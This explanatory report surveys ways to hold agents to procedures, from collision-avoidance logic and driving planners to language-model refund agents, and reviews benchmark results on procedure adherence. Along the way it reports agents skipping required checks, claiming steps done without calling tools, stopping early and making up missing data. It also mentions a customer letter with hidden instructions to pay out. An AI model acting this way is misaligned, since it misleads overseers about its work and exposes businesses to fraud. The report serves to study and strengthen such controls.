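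*KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (AIN, 2026) quotes a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS who expects airliners to adopt ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, because the US requirement applies only to entirely new aircraft designs. Congress could speed up adoption. *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (Noëth, 2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle in November 2026 to require more aircraft to carry receivers for the positions that other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X needs these receivers, but they are only one part of the system.

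Until then, the evidence for ACAS Xa comes from simulations and test flights. Developers flew 279 scripted encounters and later spent nine months flying the system around the United States, which showed that the traffic warnings and the tracking software needed changes. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory to maneuver, so analysts can study unnecessary advisories in detail, but there is no such message when a system fails to issue an advisory it should have.

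### Written and learned drivers

In automated driving, the comparison has changed since 2023. The nuPlan benchmark tests planners, the programs that decide where a car should go next, on scenes from recorded traffic. In an open-loop test, the planner predicts what the human driver did, without affecting the scene. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its decisions affect the situations it faces next.

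*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that planners trained to imitate people predicted human driving well but drove poorly in the closed-loop test, where small errors took the car into situations that the training data did not contain. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed had the best closed-loop driving of its time but made very poor open-loop predictions. A planner can therefore drive well without driving like a person, and a passenger who expects human habits may predict its behavior poorly.

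PDM-Closed builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. Suppose a is 1 meter per second squared, v is 10 meters per second, v₀ is 15 meters per second and s* is 17 meters. With a gap of 34 meters, the car accelerates at about 0.55 meters per second squared. With a gap of 17 meters, it slows at about 0.2 meters per second squared. A passenger could calculate this in advance, but PDM-Closed also generates several possible paths, simulates each one and scores it on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. Predicting its choice means running those simulations, though an engineer can look up afterwards why one path scored higher than another.

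The 2023 result may have made rule-based planners look better than they are. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that presents nuPlan's results, points out that the simulated traffic followed a formula similar to the Intelligent Driver Model, which may have given planners based on that model an unfair advantage. The simulator could also make objects suddenly appear in front of the car if a planner drove faster than the human in the recording. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* acknowledges that learned planners had already driven on real roads, while deploying rule-based ones remained a significant challenge.

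Learned planners have since taken the lead. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that the best open-source results on nuPlan come from FlowDrive*, a learned planner that generates paths with a technique also used to generate images. *Mosaic* combines FlowDrive* with the rule-based PDM-Closed, so written rules remain useful even alongside a stronger learned planner. These rankings cover open-source planners in simulation, not the software in commercial robotaxis, which may apply quite different checks to a learned planner.

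The change in ranking concerns only how well the planners drive. FlowDrive* is still not readable, PDM-Closed has no new guarantee, and the benchmark does not test whether people can predict what either planner will do. Collision avoidance had a theorem that covered every grid point in the table. A comparable theorem for city driving would need assumptions about pedestrians, cyclists and drivers at every junction, and it could not assume that none of them turn.

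### Narrow choices and good simulators

Pilots receive one of 16 vertical advisories, or none, so Jeannin and colleagues could work out a safe region for each advisory. A driving planner has more freedom but still only steers, accelerates and brakes, while nobody could list a refund agent's options this way.

Aviation also has an exact definition of failure and good data on how aircraft behave. If a near collision occurs in one encounter in a billion, an ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate the rate. Engineers can reduce that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often and correcting for this in the result, but the correction works only if they know how likely each encounter is in real traffic. A shop has no comparable model of its customers, and even in aviation the estimates are less certain for new types of aircraft, because engineers have no radar records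 of them and must rely on expert judgment.

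## Ways to impose a standard operating procedure on a language-model agent

A shop can choose how much of its refund work to leave to a language model, even if it can't simulate its customers. Suppose it has a standard operating procedure (SOP), a prescribed series of steps for a recurring task, for handling refunds. The agent should verify the customer's identity, check that the item arrived within the last 30 days, refund claims of up to $100 and pass larger ones to an employee. Developers have at least five ways to make a language-model agent follow these steps, and each leaves the model less discretion than the one before.

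### Putting the procedure in the prompt

The simplest way is to paste the four steps into the model's instructions. This guarantees only that the model receives the text, because the model still decides which tool to use for each step, what order to take the steps in, what counts as verification and when the job is finished.

Schabert and Peters (2026) point out in *One Step at a Time* that the model has to work out the process again from the text on every run. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give "check eligibility for a refund" in *Blueprint First, Model Second* as an example of an instruction that models may interpret in different ways. Similarly, a model told to "verify the customer's identity" might accept an order number in the customer's message as proof on one run and send a code to the phone number on file on another.

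The model may also skip a required step and still get the right result. If a customer requesting a refund for a cracked kettle did buy it, an agent that never checks who the buyer was will still refund the right person. The shop may not notice the missing check until someone requests a refund with a stolen order number.

When a long conversation outgrows the model's context window, software summarizes the earlier parts. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) warns that constraints such as "don't do X" can get lost in the summary. It also describes agents that declare a job done early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review.

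In return, the model can use its judgment about the procedure as a whole. If the customer mentions that the kettle is two years old, the agent can check the date first and avoid an unnecessary identity check.

### Making the wording exact

Developers can rewrite the same text so that it leaves less to interpretation. Schabert and Peters use the vocabulary of RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY for authors of internet standards. The refund procedure might become:

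```
1. You MUST call verify_identity(customer_id, order_id).
   If it returns "no match", you MUST call pass_to_employee and stop.
2. You MUST call days_since_delivery(order_id).
   If the result is above 30, you MUST refuse the refund and stop.
3. You MUST call get_price(order_id). If the price is $100 or less,
   you MUST call refund(order_id, amount), with amount equal to the price.
4. If the price is above $100, you MUST NOT call refund.
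   You MUST call pass_to_employee.
5. You MAY offer a replacement before refunding.
```

In early experiments, Schabert and Peters found that adding only the capitalized words made almost no difference. The version that helped also named the exact tools and parameters, gave thresholds and covered unusual cases.

An auditor can check the log against the written procedure to see whether verify_identity came before refund. But the model still picks every action, so nothing prevents it from calling refund first.

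Exact wording can even make shortcuts easier. Schabert and Peters found that after the rewrite, one model more often gave correct answers without calling the prescribed tools. For example, the refund text contains 30 days and $100, and the customer gives last week and $60, so the model could work out the answer without looking anything up. The shop would then rely on the customer's word for the date and the amount.

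### Releasing one instruction at a time

Schabert and Peters propose keeping the procedure on a server, which the model reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The model calls a tool named run_sop to get the first instruction, which here is to verify the customer's identity. The server releases the next instruction only after the model has reported the result in a structured record, so the model can't see later steps in advance.

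The server guarantees the order in which it releases instructions, and the records show what the model reported at each step, but the model still chooses how to carry out each step and what to report. The server releases the next instruction when the model reports that it has finished, even if the model wrote "identity verified" without calling the tool. The shop could prevent this by having the server check its own log for the tool call. The model could also call the refund tool without asking for an instruction, unless some other control prevents it.

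Hiding the later steps can keep the model from noticing errors in the procedure. For example, if the procedure's author wrote "days since the order" in the second step and "30 days from delivery" in the refusal message at the end, a model with the whole text might notice the contradiction, but a model that sees one step at a time would turn the customer away before reaching the second phrase. Schabert and Peters compare this to research on human work showing that strict checklists make people more consistent but less able to catch errors in the checklist. The step records do make it easier for people to find such an error afterwards.

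### Allowing one tool in each state

A finite-state controller is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move only along listed transitions. In the harness (the software around a model) that Dhage tested, each state allows exactly one tool, and a setting in the model's programming interface forces the model to call it. For refunds, the states could be:

```
VERIFY_IDENTITY → CHECK_DATE → CHECK_LIMIT → REFUND
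CHECK_DATE → REFUSE            if more than 30 days have passed
VERIFY_IDENTITY → EMPLOYEE     if the identity does not match
CHECK_LIMIT → EMPLOYEE         if the price is above $100
```

After each call, the controller checks that the tool's output has the right shape and data types. If it doesn't, the controller repeats the step up to a fixed number of times and then halts. Dhage's full version also makes the model submit a plan before the first call, listing the states and their tools. In a straight-line procedure like those Dhage tested, only one plan can pass, so the requirement removes variation in wording but doesn't make the model plan.

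The model now decides little more than the arguments of each call. The shop can be certain that no refund will happen until the identity tool has returned a match, which no prompt could guarantee.

When the model fails to produce a usable call, the controller halts, so an employee can notice the failure and take over. Retries are riskier. If the payment tool sends $60 and then returns a garbled receipt, the output check fails and the controller tries again. With two retries, the customer could receive $180. The payment software should reject a second refund for the same item. The controller also has no state for a customer who wants to exchange a gift, or who asks halfway through whether the shop still sells the kettle in blue.

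### Calling the model from ordinary code

The most constrained design is a program that calls a model at a few points:

```
order = the order the customer selected from a list
if identity does not match:          pass to employee; stop
if days since delivery > 30:         send refusal; stop
if order.price > 100:                pass to employee; stop
answer = model("Does this photo show a damaged " + order.item + "?", photo)
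if answer is not "yes":              pass to employee; stop
refund(order, order.price)
send(model("Write to the customer about this refund.", order))
```

This is close to the shop's original refund program, with one new judgment and a friendlier letter. The code takes the amount from the order record, so the model can't refund $600 for a $60 kettle. The model can still misjudge the photograph or promise an unapproved voucher in the letter. Like most written procedures, the program will also mishandle any case the programmer didn't think of.

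Qiu and colleagues call this arrangement "Blueprint First, Model Second". In their example, code for diagnosing a server's memory problems branches on whether a certain memory area is more than 90% full, and a model then interprets the data that the chosen branch collects. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, using the example of fetching eight web pages and summarizing each one. A model left to manage this task may fetch the first page twice, forget the fifth or stop early, while a three-line loop in code fetches all eight.

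Such code can still let a model influence the path. Qi and colleagues have a program prompt the model for the next stage and then branch on the answer. For an open-ended job, such as searching software for security flaws, the program can run a loop in which the model picks each step and the code limits the number of steps.

Fixed code can also control what information the model has when it makes a judgment. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage system that assigns customs codes to goods. Plastic filament for 3D printers belongs under a heading for plastic threads, but a model working freely may classify it by the type of plastic because it hasn't read the note that gives form priority over material. The system retrieves about 40 candidate headings, narrows them to about ten and loads the notes that apply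 to those before the model chooses further. The model could still misread a note, but the code ensures that it has the relevant ones.

### When every step runs and the refund is wrong

All these controls concern which step runs. Whether the model does the step well is a separate matter. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle also bought a $95 blender this month and mentions both order numbers in one message. The kettle is order 88213 and the blender is order 88231. The model confuses them, and the finite-state controller records this run:

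| State | Call | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | verify_identity(4417, 88231) | match | Passed |
| Check date | days_since_delivery(88231) | 12 | Passed |
| Check limit | get_price(88231) | 95.00 | Passed |
| Refund | refund(88231, 95.00) | paid | Passed |

The shop has paid $95 for a blender that works, even though the right tools ran in the right order, every result had the right type, and the amount was within the limit.

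Step-by-step delivery would not have prevented this mistake, and the records would have looked just as orderly. The program avoids it because the customer selects the order from a list. If customers write letters instead, the code has to rely on the model to identify the order, and the same mistake can happen again. Qiu and colleagues also check model outputs in their workflows, but the check they describe covers format, such as whether an answer is valid JSON (a common format for structured data).

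Catching the error requires checking content. Mandl and colleagues propose letting the agent work in any way and treating its result as a draft until it passes an exit check that people defined beforehand. For a refund, the check could require that the order belongs to the customer, that it arrived within 30 days, that the amount equals the price, and that the item on the order is the one the customer complained about. Ordinary code can test the first three conditions. The last would have stopped the blender refund, but testing it means rereading the message, perhaps with an employee or with a second model, which could make the same mistake.

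An exit check also can't undo anything the agent has already done outside its workspace. If the agent has emailed the customer a promise of $95, rejecting the draft refund doesn't unsend the email. Mandl and colleagues therefore say that effects nobody can reverse or compensate for may need a check before they happen.

### Blocking actions instead of fixing steps

Runtime rules apply such checks throughout a run. The agent chooses its own path, and the rules intervene only when it attempts something forbidden.

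Shielding comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or lets the agent choose and replaces only unsafe actions.

One of the paper's examples is a controller for a water tank. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tank overflows above 100 liters and that the valve, once open, lets in 2 liters per step for at least three steps. Opening it at 95 liters raises the level to 97, then 99, and then 101 on the third step. If no water leaves the tank in the meantime, the shield has to forbid opening the valve at any level above 94 liters.

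To work this out, the shield needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically for small simulated worlds, such as a slippery cliff beside a pool of lava, and computes the shield once, before training. The agent can then focus on learning to reach its goal, rather than learning to avoid the lava by falling into it.

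Rule languages for language-model agents usually do without a model of the environment. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define rules with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Their main example makes an agent ask for confirmation before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. Two similar rules would cover much of the refund procedure:

```
rule @identity_first              rule @large_refund
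trigger  refund                   trigger  refund
check    !identity_verified       check    amount_over_100
enforce  stop                     enforce  user_inspection
end                               end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The agent may now look up the order, ask for a photograph or suggest a replacement in any sequence, but it can't issue a refund before the identity check. Wang and colleagues also allow milder responses, such as making the model reconsider or carrying out another action instead.

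The rules are easy to read, but the name "identity_verified", like "verify-damage" earlier, could mislead a reader if the code behind it accepts any order number the customer types. Rules that block bad refunds also don't make the agent give good ones, and an agent that turned every customer away would break neither rule. AgentSpec can run a check when the agent finishes, so the shop could add a rule that sends any refusal without a date check to an employee.

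Without a model of the environment, such rules may also act too late. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a $150 refund is on its way. No rule forbids sending messages, so the message goes out before the second rule holds up the refund. The shop is then in the same position as the tank at 95 liters after the valve has opened. A shield could in principle have stopped the message, but only if someone had first modeled how messages create obligations.

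Two newer systems that Mandl and colleagues discuss apply checks at more points in a run. The OWASP Agent Control Standard defines moments at which a separate "Guardian" can allow, deny, change or escalate an action. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) checks each tool call before it runs and each result before the model can read it. It can also use a temporary branch, separate from the main run, to handle untrusted text such as a customer's letter with hidden instructions to pay $100.

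Rules work only if every relevant action is checked against them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that when an agent acts through a general command line, the surrounding software receives each action as a string of text. A dedicated refund tool has separate fields for the order and the amount, which a rule can check. The agent must also have no other way to pay. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping passwords and access tokens outside the environment where the model's code runs, so the code can't reach them however clever the model is.

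### Who should control the flow

Qi and colleagues argue that developers should never leave loops, branches and the order of known steps to a model that samples its output. They call doing so a "category error". Even a better model's rare mistakes add up over a long run, whereas a loop in code runs exactly as often as its developer specified. This is a sound argument about guarantees, but it does not show that a fixed flow makes fewer mistakes overall, because the developer may have specified the wrong thing.

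Qi and colleagues limit their claim to work with a known structure and accept that a model may be the better guide for open-ended research. Zhang and colleagues don't object to planning by models in general either. They fix the stages of customs classification because the tariff itself is divided into chapters, headings and subheadings.

The case against fixed flows is that they waste capable models and go out of date. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) makes an older version of this complaint, that engineers have to reconfigure factory automation by hand whenever products or equipment change. With language models, the flow can become outdated even if the work stays the same. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added code that periodically cleared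 the context. When they tried the next model, Opus 4.5, it didn't have the problem, and the code became "dead weight". Anthropic advises developers to keep asking what their software can stop doing.

Both sides have an interest in the positions they take, since Anthropic earns money when customers give its models more work, and Qi and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues are promoting their own frameworks. But they disagree less than it seems. The code that cleared the context made up for a weakness in the model, and such code should be removed once the model no longer has that weakness. The $100 limit reflects how much the shop is willing to risk without an employee's approval, and a better model doesn't change that by itself. Anthropic, too, recommends that software ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse.

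Whether a step belongs in code can depend on the reason for it. If the shop checks identity first because the law requires it, the order belongs in code. If it does so only because an older model used to skip the check, the shop could test whether the current model still needs the order enforced.

Developers' guidance also differs on where to start. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* tells readers to confirm that a task needs an agent, because otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) recommended first trying a single agent with the steps in its prompt, and splitting the work into a workflow only if that agent can't do it reliably. Testing whether a refund agent is reliable enough could take thousands of runs. In October 2026, Anthropic went further, advising that agents with fewer subagents (helpers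 that handle part of a task) can produce better results at lower cost.

In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the model can write the code that controls the work. This script, called a dynamic workflow, contains the loops and branches and starts subagents for the individual tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can read the script before approving it, and the subagents' tool calls go through the usual permission checks. The script can't read the clock or draw random numbers, so that running it again repeats the same calls to subagents, though their answers may still vary.

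If the shop had a model write a new script for each refund, every run would follow a readable procedure, but two identical claims for a cracked kettle might go through different procedures. At 10,000 claims a month, no manager could read every script. The shop could instead have the model write one script, let a manager correct and approve it, and use it for every claim. The shop would then again have an ordinary refund program, though one first drafted by a model.

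## Measured effects of imposed procedures on language-model agents

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well language-model agents follow business procedures, and two of them compared looser and stricter ways of imposing the same procedure. The results varied considerably between models and procedures.

### Agents with the whole procedure in the prompt

In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the full text of business procedures, such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and detecting fraud. Experts wrote the procedures, and an AI model generated simulated tools and 2,411 test cases for people to check. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average success rate, 72.4%. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3% in the same setup, so switching to a newer model can make an agent worse at a particular job. The best score on a single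 procedure ranged from 58%, for verifying business customers, to 100%, for registering patients.

Irrelevant tools lowered the success rate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 20.8% of cases when it had 26 tools for labeling video, 20 of them irrelevant. With only the six relevant tools, it succeeded in 37%.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks based on 23 procedures that business departments at the Chinese company Meituan had been giving to language models. The procedures average about 5,000 tokens. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, answered 132 tasks correctly. Models did better on deep procedures, which have long chains of conditions, than on wide ones, which have dozens of possible outcomes only a few decisions away. DeepSeek's scores imply it got roughly 55% of the deep tasks right but only about 15% of the wide ones.

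On deep procedures, models often skipped steps because they wrongly treated a condition as already met. They also tended to ignore priority rules, such as an instruction to prefer step 9 when steps 3 and 9 both apply. In one conversation, a customer threatened to complain but eventually let the matter go, and the models still recorded a complaint.

Some of these failures came from the combination of rules rather than any single rule. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had to calculate how long a service employee had left a customer waiting. It was right in 40% of cases when given the full procedure and in 90% when asked only for the calculation.

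Wang and colleagues chose inputs that users had found troublesome, so their scores are better evidence of where models fail than of how often they fail. Their July 2026 version still reports that nearly all leading models struggle. But the detailed scores in both benchmarks are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models would probably do better.

### What exact wording achieves

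Some of the difficulty comes from how the procedures are written. Nandi and colleagues cite a real patient registration document that requires staff to verify insurance in step 4 and again in step 6. It omits how to do this and why it should be done twice, which an experienced receptionist would know.

Schabert and Peters rewrote SOP-Bench's procedures to name exact tools, thresholds and exceptions. In a preliminary study on 12 of them, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 answered correctly in 60.8% of runs with the full original text in its prompt and 82.6% with the full rewritten text. Accuracy was 78.0% when the model received the rewritten text one step at a time. The rewriting therefore improved accuracy, while the stricter delivery slightly reduced it.

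The effect seems especially large for the procedure on flagging content. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, the best of the 11 models scored 60%. With the rewritten text, Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model than most of those, scored at least 88%. The two teams used different software around their models, so the comparison is rough. Schabert and Peters also corrected some procedures after trial runs on the same tasks later used for evaluation, so part of the gain might not carry over to new cases.

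Nandi and colleagues deliberately included some of the ambiguity to imitate real documents. A shop would want to remove it from its refund procedure, but to do so, someone has to know which reading is correct.

A smaller study, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), found an effect in the same direction. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 12 office tasks, with either brief instructions or detailed ones that named files and formats. The agent passed 49% of the intermediate checks with brief instructions and 69% with detailed ones. It sometimes made up data when it couldn't find a file, but did so much less often with detailed instructions. Detailed instructions didn't help with tasks that also required sending messages or coordinating several systems.

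The preliminary study also measured the shortcuts that exact wording encourages. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers reached without following the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

### One step at a time

In their main experiment in July and August 2026, Schabert and Peters gave 13 rewritten procedures to four open-weight models. Each model received every procedure in two ways, whole in the prompt and one step at a time from a server. The experiment had 15,475 trials, with one run per task under each arrangement.

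A run counted as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for that case. The results below cover 12 of the 13 procedures, because the other one branched too widely for this measure to work. In each cell, the first figure is for runs with the whole procedure in the prompt, and the second is for runs where the agent received one step at a time.

| Model | Process adherence | Path consistency | Correct answers | Correct without adherence |
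|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 65.5% → 67.8% | 4.5% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 81.7% → 79.2% | 3.1% → 0.2% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 86.9% → 82.2% | 2.1% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 87.8% → 84.0% | 2.3% → 0.2% |

Adherence rose for all four models, most for the smallest. But an agent had to call only half its tools to count as adherent. A refund agent with four tools could meet that threshold by looking up the price and issuing the refund, without checking the customer's identity or the delivery date. The measure also does not account for the order of the calls, their arguments or whether the agent used the results.

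When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence in the two strongest models was lower with step-by-step delivery than with the whole procedure in the prompt. It fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. However, SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each case needs. When the researchers inferred the list from correct runs, the comparison favored whichever delivery method had produced those runs. It therefore remains unclear which method, if either, led the stronger models to carry out the procedures more completely.

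The comparison may also favor step-by-step delivery slightly. The researchers found errors in their procedures by reading the step records and had no similar way to debug the prompt version. The steps came with extra advice, such as how to treat an empty result from a tool, so hiding the later steps may not account for the whole effect.

### Right answers without the prescribed process

Shortcuts were rare on average but very common in one procedure, which verifies business customers for a financial company. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that didn't meet the adherence threshold. Kimi K2.5 got 71 of 90 cases right, but in 34 of those it called fewer than half of the expected tools. When given one step at a time, it got 54 right, all in runs that met the threshold.

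Kimi gave fewer correct answers, but the number of correct answers backed by the procedure rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, while those backed by the procedure hardly changed, going from 37 to 35.

The lost answers may not matter if the company requires the checks to catch false entries on the application form. Like the refund agent that never verifies identity, an agent that guesses from the form will fail when someone lies.

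The sharp drop in such answers is partly due to the design, because the server withholds the later steps. The drop appeared for Ministral under every definition of adherence tested, but for the larger models it depended on the definition.

In another procedure, the shortcut scored better because the test was faulty. An agent inspecting warehouse packages was supposed to call a tool that checks whether a barcode matches the order. A bug made the tool answer according to whether the order number was even, which disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could have scored at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% when given one step at a time. It scored 57% when given the whole procedure, because it then ignored the tool and read the barcode result directly from the input. Schabert and Peters found the bug in the step records and left this procedure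 out of their main results.

### How much easier the runs were to forecast

Path consistency here is the share of adherent runs that follow the most common sequence of tool calls. It is also how often a supervisor would be right by always predicting that sequence for those runs. For DeepSeek, it was 65% when the model was given the whole procedure at once and 78% when it was given one step at a time. The improvement was statistically significant only for DeepSeek and GLM 5.

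Each task ran once per arrangement, so these figures compare different cases and don't measure repeatability. The experiment also doesn't measure forecastability directly, because no one asked supervisors to predict what an agent would do.

When the procedure had a fixed sequence, the simple forecast was almost always right. With a procedure for classifying dangerous goods, GLM 5 went from six different tool sequences to one. In two branching procedures, for customer service and for sorting emails, the most common sequence covered only 21–37% of runs. This variation isn't necessarily a fault, because different customers need different steps. A supervisor who read the customer's message first could probably predict the steps much better than the simple forecast.

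Ministral followed its procedures more often when it received them in steps, but it used about one and a half times as many different sequences. Most of the variation was in branching procedures.

### What the extra control cost

All three larger models gave fewer correct answers when they worked one step at a time, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Ministral's small gain could be due to chance.

The averages combine procedures with very different results. Success rates here count only correct answers from runs that followed the procedure, and the changes are averaged across the four models, without margins of error. Step-by-step delivery raised the success rate by 39.8 points in detecting fake traffic, where agents had often failed to follow the procedure when it was in the prompt. Ministral's rate on this task rose from 6% to 64%. But the average rate fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos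 and by 14.0 points in the harder of two procedures for detecting abuse of referral rewards.

Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to branching, because an agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead to where each choice leads. Results on the referral procedure support this explanation. Kimi K2.5 scored 96% on it when it could see the whole procedure and 85% when it couldn't. Branching alone didn't make the models fail. Nandi and colleagues report that the procedure has 28 steps and 12 decision points, yet their agents averaged 84% on it with the whole text available. Their agents averaged only 28% on labeling video, which has eight steps and two decision points but a much longer text and many more tools.

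The losses are stronger evidence against this design than against enforced procedures in general. The server released instructions in a fixed order, and the agent had to work out which ones applied. Schabert and Peters leave for future work a server that reads each tool's result and chooses the next step, as the branching controller for refunds does. They also found that the order of conditions within a procedure matters. In trial runs on customer service, step-by-step delivery trailed by 14 points because the text listed the conditions for escalating a case before those for resolving it. An AI tool read the step records and swapped the two in under a minute, which cut the gap to four points.

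Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the software resent the growing conversation to the model at every step. Storing the repeated text on the provider's side would reduce the cost considerably.

Even so, Ministral, a small model, was cheaper with the procedure split into steps (about $0.010 a run) than Kimi, a large one, was with the whole procedure in its prompt ($0.021). If refund claims resembled these tasks, a shop with 10,000 claims a month would save about $110 a month by choosing Ministral but would get about 2,000 more claims wrong.

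### A controller that seemed to make agents less repeatable

Dhage had the two small models from his baseline test repeat their loan and contract jobs under the finite-state controller, with 100 runs for each combination. The table gives the share of runs whose full record exactly matched the most common one.

| Job and model | No controller | Controller | Controller with fixed plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
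| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The controller alone made one combination significantly more repeatable and two significantly less so. The cause was again the wording of each model's plan, which this first controller did not control. How repeatable a batch of 100 runs looked depended largely on how many of the plans happened to be worded the same way.

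When Dhage added the fixed plan format, the match rose to 100% in three combinations. It reached 98% in the fourth, where the model twice failed to call a tool, although the paper's abstract reports 100% for all four. Part of the increase was automatic, because the software now recorded the approved plan in a standard form instead of the model's own words. The tool calls and outputs had hardly varied without the controller, so the experiment is weak evidence that it made the work itself more repeatable.

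The full controller used 15–17% fewer tokens than the free agent. Qwen finished 14–25% faster with it, but Gemma took 41–47% longer, perhaps because more of its plans failed the format check. Both jobs were linear sequences of four steps, so the results don't show how such a controller would handle branches.

### How tightly people hold their agents

Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used predefined workflows. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analyzed 6,003 templates that use language models, all shared publicly by users of n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting blocks on a screen. Only 23.3% of these templates run their steps in a single linear sequence.

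The researchers also traced what happens to a model's output before it can affect anything outside the workflow, for example by sending an email or changing a database:

| Path from the model's output to an outside action | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Through some workflow logic | 41.8% |
| Directly, with no check found | 26.5% |
| No outside action found | 22.7% |
| Through a person's approval | 2.8% |
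| Could not be traced | 6.2% |

The first category is defined broadly. A block that only converts the model's text into another format counts as workflow logic, even if it could never stop a bad action. The category also includes templates where one path runs through such a block and another goes straight to an email account. Only 684 templates, about 11%, had error handling that the researchers could link to the model's output.

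One of the more careful templates processes invoices. A model extracts the amounts and the vendor from the scanned text, then ordinary code fixes the formatting, checks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Unclear cases go to a person. But if the model misreads $1,500 as $150 on a new invoice, the code may miss the error because no step compares the figure with the original document.

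Public templates include tutorials and demonstrations, and a company that copies one may add an approval step before using it. Tang and colleagues also had no records of the templates running. Their counts are evidence of what people build and share, but the interviews with production teams are better evidence of what companies rely on.

### What stronger models might change

In Schabert and Peters's experiment, step-by-step delivery helped less with models that were better at following the prompt. Adherence rose by 19 points for Ministral, 11 for DeepSeek, 7 for GLM 5 and 4 for Kimi. A model that already follows nearly every procedure has little room to improve, but hiding the later steps could still make it less accurate on branching procedures. The main reason to give such a model one step at a time would be to leave a record for an auditor. However, this trend is based on only four models,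 and three of them are fairly close in ability.

None of these studies tested a leading closed model under an enforced procedure. Nandi et al. and Wang et al. included closed models from 2025, but tested them only with the whole procedure in the prompt. Dhage's models had 7 and 27 billion parameters. Any prediction of how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would respond to step-by-step delivery or a controller is therefore a guess.

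Such models may still need the control even though they follow prompts well. With the whole procedure in its prompt, Kimi K2.5 had the highest adherence, 95%, but still reached nearly half of its correct answers on business customers without the required checks. A more capable model might skip fewer steps out of confusion but might also be better at guessing the answer without them. To find out, a company would have to check the tool calls in each of its procedures separately, including the runs that ended with the right answer.

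## Turning learned behavior into readable procedures

An organization can let an agent learn what works, then turn the agent's behavior into a procedure that people can read and a machine can run without the agent. Researchers call this policy extraction or distillation. The refund shop might try it if its language-model agent has handled claims well for a year but nobody has written down how.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

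A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. For example, if the ball is to the left of the paddle, move left. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a classic extraction method called VIPER. It starts with a neural network that already plays a game well:

1. The network plays several games, and the software records every state along with the network's action.
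2. A standard program fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes take it into states that the network never reached.
4. The software looks up what the network would do in those states, adds the answers to the records and fits a new tree.

VIPER repeats the last two steps many times and keeps the best tree. These steps matter because a tree fitted only to the network's own games has no examples of how to recover from a mistake, the same problem the driving planners that imitated people had. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 small policies from neural networks in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. On simple control problems and simulated robots, plain copying worked worse than labeling the states the copy reached.

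VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose more reward. The weight is the difference between the total reward expected from the network's own action and from the worst available action. For the refund agent, asking for a photograph a step too late might cost a few cents, while paying a false $10,000 claim costs the full amount, so training should prioritize the second case. In Atari's Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and final actions) for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

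### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of tested states in which the tree and the original policy choose the same action:

fidelity = states with the same action / all states tested

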